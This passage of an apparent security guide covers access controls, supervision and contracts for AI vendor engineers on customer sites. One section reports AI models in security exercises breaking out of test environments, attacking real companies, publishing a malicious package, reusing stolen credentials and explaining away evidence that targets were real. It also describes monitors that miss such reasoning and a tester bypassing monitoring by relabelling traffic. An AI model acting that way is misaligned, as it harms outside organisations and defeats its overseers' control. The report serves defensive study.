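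Many escorts lacked the technical skill for this. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience. Suppose an engineer proposes a forty-line script to repair a server. An escort who has the clearance but cannot read code can check that somebody requested the repair and that the engineer is working on the right machine. The decisions about the script itself are left to the engineer, because the escort cannot tell whether it also copies a file elsewhere.

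The escorts formally held the access, but the foreign engineers directed much of what was done with it, including work on systems that held some of the government's most sensitive data. ProPublica reported that the arrangement left this data vulnerable, not that anyone had stolen it. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence of safety here, because many of the people responsible for spotting one could not have recognised it.

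The department did not discover the problem itself, and officials under three presidents had missed it. According to ProPublica, a source told the reporter Renee Dudley about the practice, which she at first thought sounded like a conspiracy theory. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

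Microsoft then stopped using engineers based in China for the department's systems. The department banned all its cloud suppliers from using staff there and required them to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. The ban deals with the most alarming part of the arrangement, but escorts who could not follow the work of engineers in China will have the same difficulty with engineers in other countries. The record is more useful than the ban, provided that someone who understands it reads it. Microsoft had also used similar escorts in GCC, another of its government clouds, and declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using them.

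The missing control was supervision by people able to judge the work. This makes the case the closest parallel to an embedded AI engineer, although embedded engineers work in the customer's building, where it is easier to ask them questions, and those at the NSA would ordinarily need their own clearances. But a customer usually hires them because its own staff cannot do the work, so those staff will struggle to check it. A hospital's network manager could sit beside the engineer all day and still be unable to tell whether the work was sound.

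Microsoft had also devised the escort system itself, to satisfy officials worried about its foreign staff. A vendor asked how its own engineers should be supervised will naturally choose a method that does not slow them down. The customer should at least decide who supervises the engineers and what those supervisors need to know.

### Test models that reached real systems

A model that can run commands, sign in to accounts and change records has privileged access, much like a technician. A supplier can therefore cause a breach that none of its employees intended.

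On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and nine days later announced three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its longer assessment in September added a fourth. All four occurred in security exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, a Claude model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of what Anthropic described as a misunderstanding with Irregular.

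The access therefore came from the test environment, though the models then extended it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public Python package repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

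Anthropic said the organisations in the first three incidents had not noticed anything. Its own search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident, which came to light in August while staff were gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a person or program watching them live would have had time to intervene.

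Isolation was the obvious missing control. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Putting a clear scope in writing takes little effort, and any professional testing firm would expect one.

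But clearer instructions might not have stopped Mythos 5. With more evidence that its surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after this further work it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

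In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The figures suggest improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the model's restraint alone.

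Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A second set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Microsoft's escorts had a similar weakness, because a supervisor who depends on the worker's explanation will tend to approve the work.

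Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right for a bank that uses the model to draft letters, but it is less reassuring for a red team in a restricted-access programme, which gives the model exactly that instruction and works with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than by accident, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

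### Which kind of failure matters most on site

Most of these cases involved more than one kind of failure. The fourth parties in the table are those of the AI vendor's customer.

| Case | Insider | Stolen credential | Fourth party | Weak supervision | Model action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's employee apparently helped the group | No theft reported; the group used that employee's credentials | The contractor; Mercor, whose leaked data helped | Use continued for at least two weeks | None reported |
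| Cathedral, October 2026 | None reported | Not disclosed | Suppliers of Anthropic's business software | Monitoring flagged only some of the activity | Cathedral's agents found the way in |
| Digital escorts, reported July 2025 | Opportunity, but no reported misuse | None reported | None reported | The main failure; it lasted nearly a decade | None |
| Test incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | None | Mythos 5 used credentials exposed by its own package | Irregular, which built the exercises | Nobody stopped the runs while they were under way | The main failure, together with the missing isolation |

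Weak supervision matters most for a customer with vendor staff on site, because the customer controls the building, the accounts and the records, and so can do more about supervision than about other failures. Supervision also affects how long every other failure lasts. Stolen credentials may well be more common, but four cases are too few to establish how often each kind of failure occurs. The target's own monitoring helped to catch the intruders only in the Cathedral case, and those intruders were already planning to report themselves.

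A malicious engineer is the most frightening possibility, but probably not the most likely. At the invented rate of one in 1,000, a customer with six embedded engineers would have about a 0.6% chance of an insider incident in a year, compared with 86% for 2,000 users. But each engineer could do much more damage than an ordinary user, and the customer has to rely partly on the vendor's judgement of its staff. In October a former OpenAI engineer was facing accusations of hiding a recording device in one of the company's restricted conference rooms. If they are true, even a leading AI company could not be sure of someone it had hired itself.

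Honest mistakes are a more ordinary reason to supervise. An engineer in a hurry may give a service account too many rights, or connect a model to a live network believing it is a test copy. A colleague who understands the work has a fair chance of noticing either mistake the same day. If nobody at the customer can do this, the customer should pay an independent specialist to check the riskiest changes, even though this adds another supplier.

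## Access controls for vendor staff on the customer's site

A customer can set most of the limits on an embedded engineer before the engineer arrives, when no urgent repair is waiting. The most useful public checklist for this is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) released the current version, 5.2.0, in August 2025, mainly to make software updates safer. US government agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, while private companies can use whichever parts they need.

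Each control has a code, such as MA-5 for maintenance staff. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reprints NIST's text and marks which controls it requires of services in Classes B, C and D, with D the most demanding. NIST leaves each organisation to set many details, including most time limits. A customer could therefore adopt a rule to close temporary accounts after a set period, choose five years, and still comply on paper.

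A customer would build the controls in roughly the order below. The delays are rough estimates for a mid-sized company.

| Control | Failure it mainly prevents | Cost in speed | NIST control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts issued by the customer | Nobody can tell who acted, or close one person's access | About a day per engineer | AC-2 |
| Background and nationality checks | Access for someone the customer or the law would exclude | Days or weeks; often months for a security clearance | PS-3, PS-7, MA-5 |
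| Customer-owned devices | Files leaving, or malicious software arriving, on a vendor laptop | A few days; engineers lose familiar tools | AC-20(3), MA-3 |
| Least privilege | One account that reaches everything | A wait whenever a task needs a new right | AC-6 |
| Just-in-time access | A thief using an idle account | Minutes per request, if an approver is free | AC-2(2), MA-4, MA-5 |
| Approval by a competent employee | A careless or harmful change | Hours for a simple change, days for a complex one | MA-2, MA-5, AC-5 |
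| Session recording the vendor cannot edit | Actions that nobody can reconstruct | Almost none for engineers; many hours for reviewers | AU-14, AU-9 |
| Limits on data leaving the site | Records or lists of flaws reaching outsiders | An hour or more per file | AC-4, MA-3(3) |
| Removal on the last day | Access that outlives the project | An hour or two, if the customer has kept a list | PS-7, AC-2 |

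### Accounts, checks and devices

Suppose a bank brings in six vendor engineers to connect a model to its payment records. It gives each engineer a personal account on the bank's own sign-in system. If they shared an account called "vendor-support" and one of them deleted a table, the log would show only the shared account, and the bank would have to ask the vendor which engineer had done it. Accounts on the vendor's sign-in system would be little better, because the bank would depend on the vendor to close them, and anyone who broke into that system might get into the bank as well.

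Each engineer also signs in with a hardware key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that drew on 39 experts, found that stolen credentials and access that remains after it is no longer needed make every other risk worse. The paper is about outsiders who test AI models, but a bank with outside engineers has the same two problems.

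Under PS-3 the bank screens people before it gives them access, and under PS-7 it holds outside companies to its own rules on staff. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* adds that cloud companies must document any nationality requirement for each type of account, or state that there is none. A customer could have used an up-to-date list of this kind to identify within an hour which engineers the June 2026 export-control order affected. For classified systems, an optional addition to MA-5 limits maintenance to US citizens. A private company should take legal advice before it turns an engineer away over nationality, because discrimination law may forbid this unless another law requires it.

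A background check can reveal a conviction or a false CV, but it does little to protect against an honest engineer who makes mistakes or one who becomes dishonest after passing it.

The bank then lends each engineer a laptop that it owns and manages. Otherwise its network diagrams and sample records would leave the site on the vendor's machines every evening. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives several precedents from other fields. For example, a bank under inspection by the European Central Bank provides the inspectors with workstations in a lockable room. Visitors to the US facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence hand over their personal devices at the door.

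Engineers will dislike this control more than the others because it separates them from their own diagnostic tools. Under MA-3, the bank can approve the tools engineers need and check those tools for malicious code. It should also decide which AI assistants the engineers may use on its code. Pasting a faulty program into an assistant on the vendor's servers sends the program outside the bank, even if nobody copies a file.

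### Narrow permissions for short periods

AC-6, the control on least privilege, limits people to the access their assigned tasks require. An engineer connecting the payment records might start with a test copy of invented payments and later get read-only access to the real ones. Only the person who installs the finished program needs permission to change a live system, and only the part the program uses.

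Hurel and her colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access for an outside tester. An embedded engineer who can edit the model's instructions and tools has nearly the same power. The bank should treat permission to edit them as privileged access, even though it may look on screen like permission to edit a document.

FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes a much stricter option, AC-6(6), which bans outsiders from privileged access. FedRAMP does not require it in any class, and it might not cover an embedded engineer, because an organisation may treat a long-term contractor as one of its own users. If the bank applied it to the six engineers, a bank employee would have to type every privileged command while an engineer gave directions. That is sensible for a rare change to the payment system itself, but it would make an ordinary project very slow.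 The employee might also not understand the commands, which was the problem with Microsoft's digital escorts.

With just-in-time access, the engineers' accounts have no privileged rights for most of the week. An engineer who needs them files a request that names the task, the system, the rights and the duration. A bank employee approves the request, and the access system grants the rights and removes them when the time is up. In its notes on MA-5, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, NIST accepts that vendors may need privileged access with little or no notice. It suggests temporary credentials that work once or for a very limited time.

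The access system must also end any open session when a person's access expires, because on some systems someone who is already signed in keeps their old rights until they sign out.

NIST's rules on remote maintenance can apply to someone sitting in the building, though engineers and their managers may assume otherwise. STIGViewer's *Nonlocal Maintenance*, which reproduces NIST's notes, shows that MA-4 covers work over an internal network as well as an external one. An engineer at a desk on the third floor who repairs a server in the basement is doing nonlocal maintenance. The bank has to approve and monitor the work, require a strong sign-in, keep records and end the connection afterwards. It can also have a named employee approve each session and somebody verify that the connection has closed. Both additions fit just-in-time access well, but FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* does not mark either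 as a requirement in any class.

### What fewer account-hours are worth

Six engineers with standing accounts have 6 × 24 × 365 = 52,560 account-hours of access a year. If each gets two four-hour windows a week instead, the total falls to 6 × 2 × 4 × 52 = 2,496, a cut of about 95%.

The likely harm will fall by less than that. Most of the standing access was idle, since six people working 40 hours a week use at most 12,480 account-hours a year. Removing the idle hours does protect the bank against a thief who signs in late on a Sunday, when nobody is watching. But a thief who has everything needed to sign in as one of the engineers, and who tries once at a random moment, has about a 5% chance of finding the privileged rights switched on (8 hours out of 168), and one who can keep trying for a week will find them switched on.

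Serious damage also takes much less than four hours. At 100 megabytes a second, a 30-gigabyte database takes five minutes to copy. A dishonest engineer can simply wait for the next window. Honest engineers make mistakes while working, which they now do inside the windows, and they may make a few more if they hurry to finish before a window closes. An engineer's changes can also outlast the window. For example, a new account or a program that sends out files every night will still be there the next morning.

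Account-hours also don't measure what the account can reach. An hour of full control over the payment system is far more dangerous than a month of reading test data. The bank would learn more by counting the access windows that allowed changes to a live system and asking whether each was necessary. Requiring a request to open each window is probably at least as useful as shortening the hours, because an employee has to look at the work beforehand and a reviewer can later compare the request with the recording.

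### Who prepares a change and who approves it

NIST control MA-5 requires a customer to appoint technically competent people to supervise maintenance staff who lack the required authorisation. NIST's notes say this competence must relate to the maintenance being done. FedRAMP also requires escorts to be "technically qualified" in Classes C and D. Many of the digital escorts would have struggled to meet that standard.

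Once an engineer has full authorisation, MA-5 no longer requires a competent supervisor, and the customer has only to verify the authorisation. A cleared engineer at an intelligence agency could therefore work unsupervised, although a clearance does not show that the engineer's script is sound. MA-2 still obliges the agency to approve and monitor all maintenance, but it does not require the approver to understand the work. A customer with embedded engineers should insist on a competent approver, whatever clearances the engineers hold.

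The engineer who prepares a change should not also approve it. NIST calls this separation of duties (AC-5). At the bank, an engineer drafts changes to the model's instructions in a test copy. An employee compares the two versions line by line, runs the bank's tests and approves the change. A separate program then installs exactly the approved version, so neither person needs permission to edit the live instructions. Afterwards, as MA-2 requires, the bank checks that its other security controls still work.

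Two engineers from the same vendor should not approve each other's changes, because they share an employer, a deadline and probably the same habits. For the most dangerous commands, the bank can use software that requires approval from two people before it acts, which NIST calls dual authorisation. No FedRAMP class includes this control either, so a customer that asks only for "FedRAMP controls" will not get it.

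OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* recommends that the person who grants access should not control the records of how people use it. An administrator who controlled both could grant an engineer too much access and then delete the evidence. A company with only four IT staff can still separate these duties by having one person approve changes, another grant access and a third keep the records. If it cannot spare a third person, an outside security firm could keep the records.

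### The model's own account

The finished tool signs in to the payment records through a service account, which needs its own limits. AC-6 applies to people and to programs acting for them. STIGViewer's *Least Privilege* explains that a program should have no more access than its job requires.

The bank can base the tool's access limits on the task it performs. If the tool summarises about 400 suspicious payments a day, its account should be able to read those payments and the related customer files, but not change them or create other accounts. A daily cap of a few thousand records would allow for busy days. A request for a million records would then fail and trigger an alarm, whether it came from a thief, a faulty program or the model itself.

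Attackers also steal the credentials that vendors' software uses to reach customer data. Hurel and colleagues recount that in August 2025 Google reported the theft of access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, which the attackers used to take large volumes of customer data. A token is a stored credential that a program presents in place of a password, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to deceive an engineer or wait for the engineer to sign in.

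The service account also needs a log separate from the engineers'. An engineer who can sign in as the service account can act without leaving their own name, so the bank should forbid this and keep the credential where engineers cannot read it. The log should identify a program by the credential it used, because a program can easily give itself a false label. A METR staff member found a similar weakness during three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so the tester could bypass it entirely by changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic.

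If an engineer uses an AI agent to do part of the installation, the agent should also have its own account. Otherwise the bank cannot tell which commands the engineer typed and which the agent issued.

### Recordings the vendor cannot edit

Session audit (AU-14) lets a customer record or watch what a person does while signed in. Tenable's *Session Audit*, which reproduces an earlier version of the control, gives keystrokes, websites and file transfers as examples. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* does not require AU-14 in any class, so a customer has to choose to add it. NIST requires the organisation to consult its lawyers, because a recording of an engineer's screen may contain passwords, private messages and other people's payments.

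An engineer with full control of a server can usually switch off a recorder that runs on it, so the bank should make the engineers connect through a gateway, a separate computer that passes on their commands and records them. No vendor employee should have an administrator's account on the gateway or on the machine that stores the recordings. Under AU-9 and its optional additions, the bank can also write the recordings to media that nobody can overwrite and require two people to approve any deletion. If recording fails, the gateway should close the session.

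Recording barely slows the engineers down, but reviewing takes a lot of the bank's time. The windows in the earlier example would produce up to 2,496 hours of recordings a year, too many for one full-time employee to watch at normal speed. A 5% sample would take about 125 hours. It makes sense to run a text search for commands that create accounts, copy large amounts of data or change the logging, and to watch those sessions first. The bank can also compare the recordings with its door records, and should telephone an engineer whose account is still active an hour after the door records show them leaving.

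The recordings also need protection, since they show how the bank's systems work and where they are weak. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) recommends the same just-in-time approach for access to logs, though as an option. A reviewer would then be given access to one recording for one purpose, rather than to the whole archive.

### What leaves the site, and when the engineer does

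Embedded engineers often have a good reason to send files out of the bank. If the model keeps misreading a certain kind of payment, the vendor's developers will want to see an example. The bank can route every outgoing file through one checkpoint, where an employee removes names and account numbers or asks the engineer to reproduce the fault with invented data. This may take an hour or more per file. The bank should normally refuse to release a list of unrepaired flaws.

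Other institutions have used such checks for years. Charnock and colleagues point to research centres that hold health records and screen results before researchers take them away. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on computers that its owner controls, and cannot take copies. Under MA-3(3), before a device leaves the site, the bank must verify that it holds none of the bank's information, wipe it, or keep it. These measures catch ordinary copying, but they will not stop someone from photographing a screen in an office that allows phones.

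On an engineer's last day, the bank closes their account, collects their laptop, key and badge, and replaces any shared password they might know. It also removes login keys, scheduled programs, invitations to chat channels and network connections to the vendor. The bank needs to record these things as engineers create them, because nobody will remember them all a year later. Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as the hardest to detect and revoke, so the bank should search the servers most carefully. The next morning, an employee should try the old credentials to make sure they fail.

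PS-7 also requires the vendor to tell the customer when a member of its staff with access leaves or moves to another role. Cloudaware's *PS-7 External Personnel Security (L)(M)(H)* gives a FedRAMP limit of 24 hours for this notice, though FedRAMP's current page does not specify a period. Even 24 hours is too long for someone the vendor has just dismissed. The bank should set an end date for every account when it creates it, and extend the date if the project runs late. The end date will sometimes lock out an engineer who is still working, but that engineer will report the problem at once, while a forgotten account can stay open unnoticed.

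### Emergency access

The tool will eventually fail at night when nobody is available to approve a repair. If the customer has no plan for this, somebody will probably lend a password. NIST's AC-3(10) allows for an audited override, which lets a person bypass the normal controls under preset conditions while the system records it. Under AC-2(2), the system should automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts.

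The bank might keep a sealed emergency credential that works for two hours. An engineer can use it only after telephoning the duty manager and giving a reason. Opening it alerts the security team and starts a recording, and the system blocks access if the recorder isn't working. The duty manager can at least confirm that there is an emergency and that the caller is the engineer, even if they can't judge the repair.

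A competent employee reviews every emergency session the next working day. The reviewer watches the whole recording, compares it with the reason the engineer gave, and looks for changes the repair did not require. The bank then replaces the credential and puts the repair through the ordinary approval process, even though it is already running. If the reviewer rejects the repair, the engineer has to undo it.

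Many urgent repairs can wait if the customer's staff can switch the tool off. A bank that can summarise payments by hand for a night doesn't need to let anyone change its live systems at 2 a.m. Switching the tool off also takes fewer access rights and less skill than repairing it. A hospital or an intelligence agency in the middle of an operation may not be able to do without the tool, so it should have someone on call who is competent to approve repairs.

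Engineers tend to make a habit of emergency access because it is faster than requesting ordinary approval. The bank should count how often they use it. Two uses a year are probably real emergencies, but if engineers use it twice a week, ordinary approval probably takes too long, and the bank should speed it up before they stop requesting it.

### Supervisors who cannot judge the work, and knowledge that leaves

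The design depends on a competent approver, and many customers with embedded engineers have none. Some checks need less expertise, though. The approver can ask the engineer to state in advance which files will change, what the tool should do differently and how to reverse the change, then check the bank's own logs for anything else that changed. An employee who can't read the script can still notice that it changed eleven files when the engineer had listed three. The bank can also ask another company's model to explain the script, which is cheap and may catch an obvious problem, though the employee will have no good way to check the explanation. For changes to permissions, logging or external connections, the bank should pay an independent specialist and accept a delay of perhaps several days.

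No device or gateway can remove what an engineer remembers. NIST's remedy is modest: before people get access, they acknowledge in writing that their duty to protect the information continues after they leave. The bank can also limit how much each engineer learns. The engineer who writes the model's instructions doesn't need to see the network diagram, and none of the six needs a complete list of the bank's weaknesses. But dividing the knowledge means more meetings and handovers, and an engineer who sees only part of a system will take longer to find a fault in it.

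Some professions restrict where people may work next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from an institution they examined until a year after they leave their agency. That rule suits examiners, who rarely need to join the banks they inspect. It would be much harder to apply to embedded engineers, who usually move on to another customer in the same industry. A shorter ban covering only a few direct competitors might be realistic, but the vendor would probably charge for it.

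### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies face a similar problem when outside evaluators inspect them on site. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, the first such visit to examine a leading developer's internal systems. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei has since promised evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams.

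The safeguards recommended for an AI vendor's visitors are mostly the same as those a customer would apply to the vendor's staff. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed devices, background checks, least privilege, escorts, activity logs and quick removal of access. Hurel and her colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for departures and a search for dormant accounts. An AI vendor that applies these rules to its own visitors will find it hard to call them unreasonable when a bank applies them to the vendor's engineers.

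Neither paper measures how well the controls work. Hurel and her colleagues call their risk ratings indicative, and Google supported their project. Charnock and colleagues expect escorts and background checks to slow an assessment, but give no figures. The OpenAI visit does suggest that limited access slows evaluators down. It was planned for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so the evaluators could clarify questions and deal with gaps in their earlier drafts. The size of the incident may explain part of the delay.

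An evaluator needs freedom to look for problems that nobody expected, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any further access an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse. By contrast, a customer should refuse an embedded engineer further access unless the task needs it. Readers would have little reason to trust an evaluator's findings if OpenAI could rewrite the evaluator's notes, but a bank can inspect an engineer's notes before the notes leave the site without undermining the purpose of the visit.

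Evaluators mainly read records, interview staff and test safeguards, and European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access. Embedded engineers usually have to change the systems they work on, which makes their mistakes more dangerous and justifies closer supervision. A bank may find this supervision hard to provide because, unlike an AI company hosting an evaluator, it may have no staff who know the model as well as the visitor does.

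Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to stay permanently, because AI companies change their systems so often that a periodic inspection soon goes out of date. They acknowledge that permanent evaluators may grow too close to the people they inspect, and suggest rotating them or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. A bank might adapt the outside review by asking an employee from another department to check the engineers' access every few months. It has less reason to keep the engineers permanently, since its own staff need to learn the work.

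## Contracts, supervisory rules and exit plans

A customer controls who enters its building and which accounts they receive, but it has to negotiate how much warning the vendor gives before changing a model and what happens to its data when the work ends. European law already sets some of these negotiated terms for banks.

### What European law requires of a bank

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Articles 28 to 30 cover their contracts with suppliers of digital services. A bank that hands work to a supplier, including the vendor of an AI model, remains fully responsible for its legal duties.

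Before signing, the bank must investigate the supplier and look for conflicts of interest, such as an embedded engineer recommending more of their employer's product. The bank must also decide whether the service supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm its finances, services or legal compliance. If so, it must tell its supervisor about the planned contract and consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable". Suppliers of restricted models will often fit that description. The law still allows the bank to use such a supplier if it has weighed the alternatives and has an exit plan.

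Article 30 of DORA requires every contract to state where the supplier will process data, what help it will give during an incident and how the bank will get its data back. Contracts for critical functions must also include precise performance targets, "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and a duty to notify the bank of anything that might materially affect the service. The supplier must also agree to keep working for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

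Standard terms that let a vendor suspend service without minimum notice are hard to reconcile with these requirements. A European bank that accepts such terms has probably not met Article 30, and will have to negotiate better ones or keep the model out of critical functions. Even a well-drafted transition period would not have helped in June 2026, because a contract cannot oblige a vendor to break an export-control order.

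The exit strategy required by Article 28 is therefore more useful if access is suddenly cut off. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It needs a documented plan that it has "sufficiently tested", with alternative suppliers or a way to bring the work in-house. If a model has no close substitute, the bank may be able to meet this requirement only by keeping a way to do the work without it.

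### Supervision of the suppliers themselves

DORA also lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The cloud provider that runs a bank's model may therefore be under direct supervision while the model's developer is not. The supervisors update the list every year, so a bank should check the latest version.

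Designation gives supervisors information about a vendor but does not guarantee continued service to its customers. Under DORA, a vendor that withholds documents or obstructs an investigation faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, the maximum fine would be $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million in all. These fines do not cover a failure to follow the supervisors' recommendations. To inspect offices in San Francisco, supervisors would need the vendor's consent and no objection from the American authorities. If a vendor resisted an inspection, national supervisors could require banks to end their contracts with it, which might well hurt the banks more than the vendor.

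The UK has had a similar regime for critical third parties since January 2025. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority then hold those suppliers to rules on testing and incident reporting, while banks keep their own duties. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

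In the United States, the three main federal banking regulators issued joint guidance in June 2023 that covers supplier relationships from planning and selection to termination. It is not legally binding, but examiners consider it when they visit a bank. Under the guidance, a bank with little bargaining power should work out which protections the contract lacks and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. It might also negotiate jointly with other customers, or do the work itself.

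These rules all predate Glasswing and Daybreak, so a bank that joins either programme has to apply general principles to a supplier that can choose its customers and may lose permission to serve them.

### What the US government obtained for itself

An April 2025 memorandum on AI purchasing from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells American agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one vendor, for example by securing the right to move their data and models. It exempts national security systems, so it would not normally cover the NSA's use of Mythos.

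The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government. GSA issued its clause on large language models in late September 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA also planned to include the clause in its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November.

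The clause went through two drafts, and the changes suggest which terms vendors resist most. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. It would have barred a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. GSA had dropped that term by June, as Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains. It also dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In March, the Department of Defense had excluded Anthropic for refusing to grant much the same freedom that GSA gave up in June.

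GSA published the second draft of the clause for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still objected to the terms on data ownership. It also said that passing the clause's duties on to developers of open-weight models would be unworkable. In the final version, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.

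The final clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. A private customer should ask for the same clause, because without it the vendor could undo a negotiated promise by posting new terms on its website.

### What a customer without an alternative can win

A private customer rarely has the government's buying power, but it can copy the clause's structure. The chances in the table are rough judgements for a customer with no comparable supplier. Few signed agreements are public, so there is little evidence to check these judgements against.

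| Clause | What to ask for | Chance of winning it | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Advance notice of new versions; prompt notice of changes to filters and instructions | Good for versions, poor for filters | Run a private test every week |
| Pinned versions | A fixed version until a stated date, with time to test its successor | Good for months, poor for years | Start testing each successor on release day |
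| Suspension | Written reasons, a contact at all hours, notice where the law allows | Good for reasons, poor for notice | Keep a fallback ready |
| Data use and retention | No training on the data; short retention; a record of who reads it | Good on training, mixed on the rest | Keep the most sensitive data out |
| Audit | Independent reports every year; inspection for critical uses | Good for reports, poor for inspection | Limit what the model can reach |
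| Fourth parties | A list of suppliers that handle the data or can use the model | Fair for a list, poor for a veto | Map the likely suppliers and plan for their failure |
| Staff conduct | Site rules, limits on what engineers report back, removal on request | Very good | Refuse entry and use other staff |
| Incident reporting | A first warning within 24 hours | Fair | Watch access logs and public reports |
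| Help on exit | Documents, data, deletion and some paid staff time | Good, except for the model itself | Collect the documents as the work proceeds |

A customer has the most influence before the first engineer arrives. A year later, the vendor will know how dependent the customer has become, because the vendor's engineers built the system. European banks also have some collective influence, since they all need the Article 30 terms in contracts for critical functions. A vendor that refuses those terms gives up such work across the European banking market.

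### Model changes and suspension

Under GSA's clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the clause, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so customers may already have been using the altered model for weeks. The notice must at least describe the change, its purpose, the contractor's evaluation and any harm found.

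For planned replacements, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency that buys through an intermediary has less protection. If the developer retires the model, the intermediary only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. A customer buying this way should ask to see the developer's own notice.

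A private contract should define a "change" to include new filters, system instructions and routing, because these can change even when the model version is pinned. The vendor will object that advance warning of a new filter helps people who want to get round it, which is a fair concern in a cyber programme. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to report afterwards that something changed, and when, without explaining how the filter works. The customer can then compare the date with its own test results.

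The customer should base the notice period on a measurement of how long it takes to replace the model. If a trial replacement took 45 days, 30 days' notice is too short.

Vendors will insist on being able to suspend an account at once, and they should have that right. Someone who has stolen a red team's credentials could be attacking a hospital with them. The customer can more usefully negotiate over how far the suspension reaches and what happens next. For example, the contract could provide:

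*If the Vendor suspends any part of the service, it will limit the suspension to the users or functions concerned, state its reasons in writing within one working day unless the law forbids this, and charge no fees for the suspended part.*

This wording would stop one contractor's mistake from shutting down a whole security department, and it places little burden on an honest vendor. It would offer less protection against a government order. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, told SC Media UK that export controls usually set out restrictions in advance, so businesses can arrange their contracts around them. Businesses had no chance to do this before the June order.

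### Data, audits and the vendor's own suppliers

Vendors often promise not to train on a business customer's data, but in a restricted programme a vendor may insist on keeping recent records. The customer can accept a short retention period and still ask for a log of every vendor employee who opens those records. GSA's clause requires something similar for AI agents, including a summary of human reviewers' access where the system records it.

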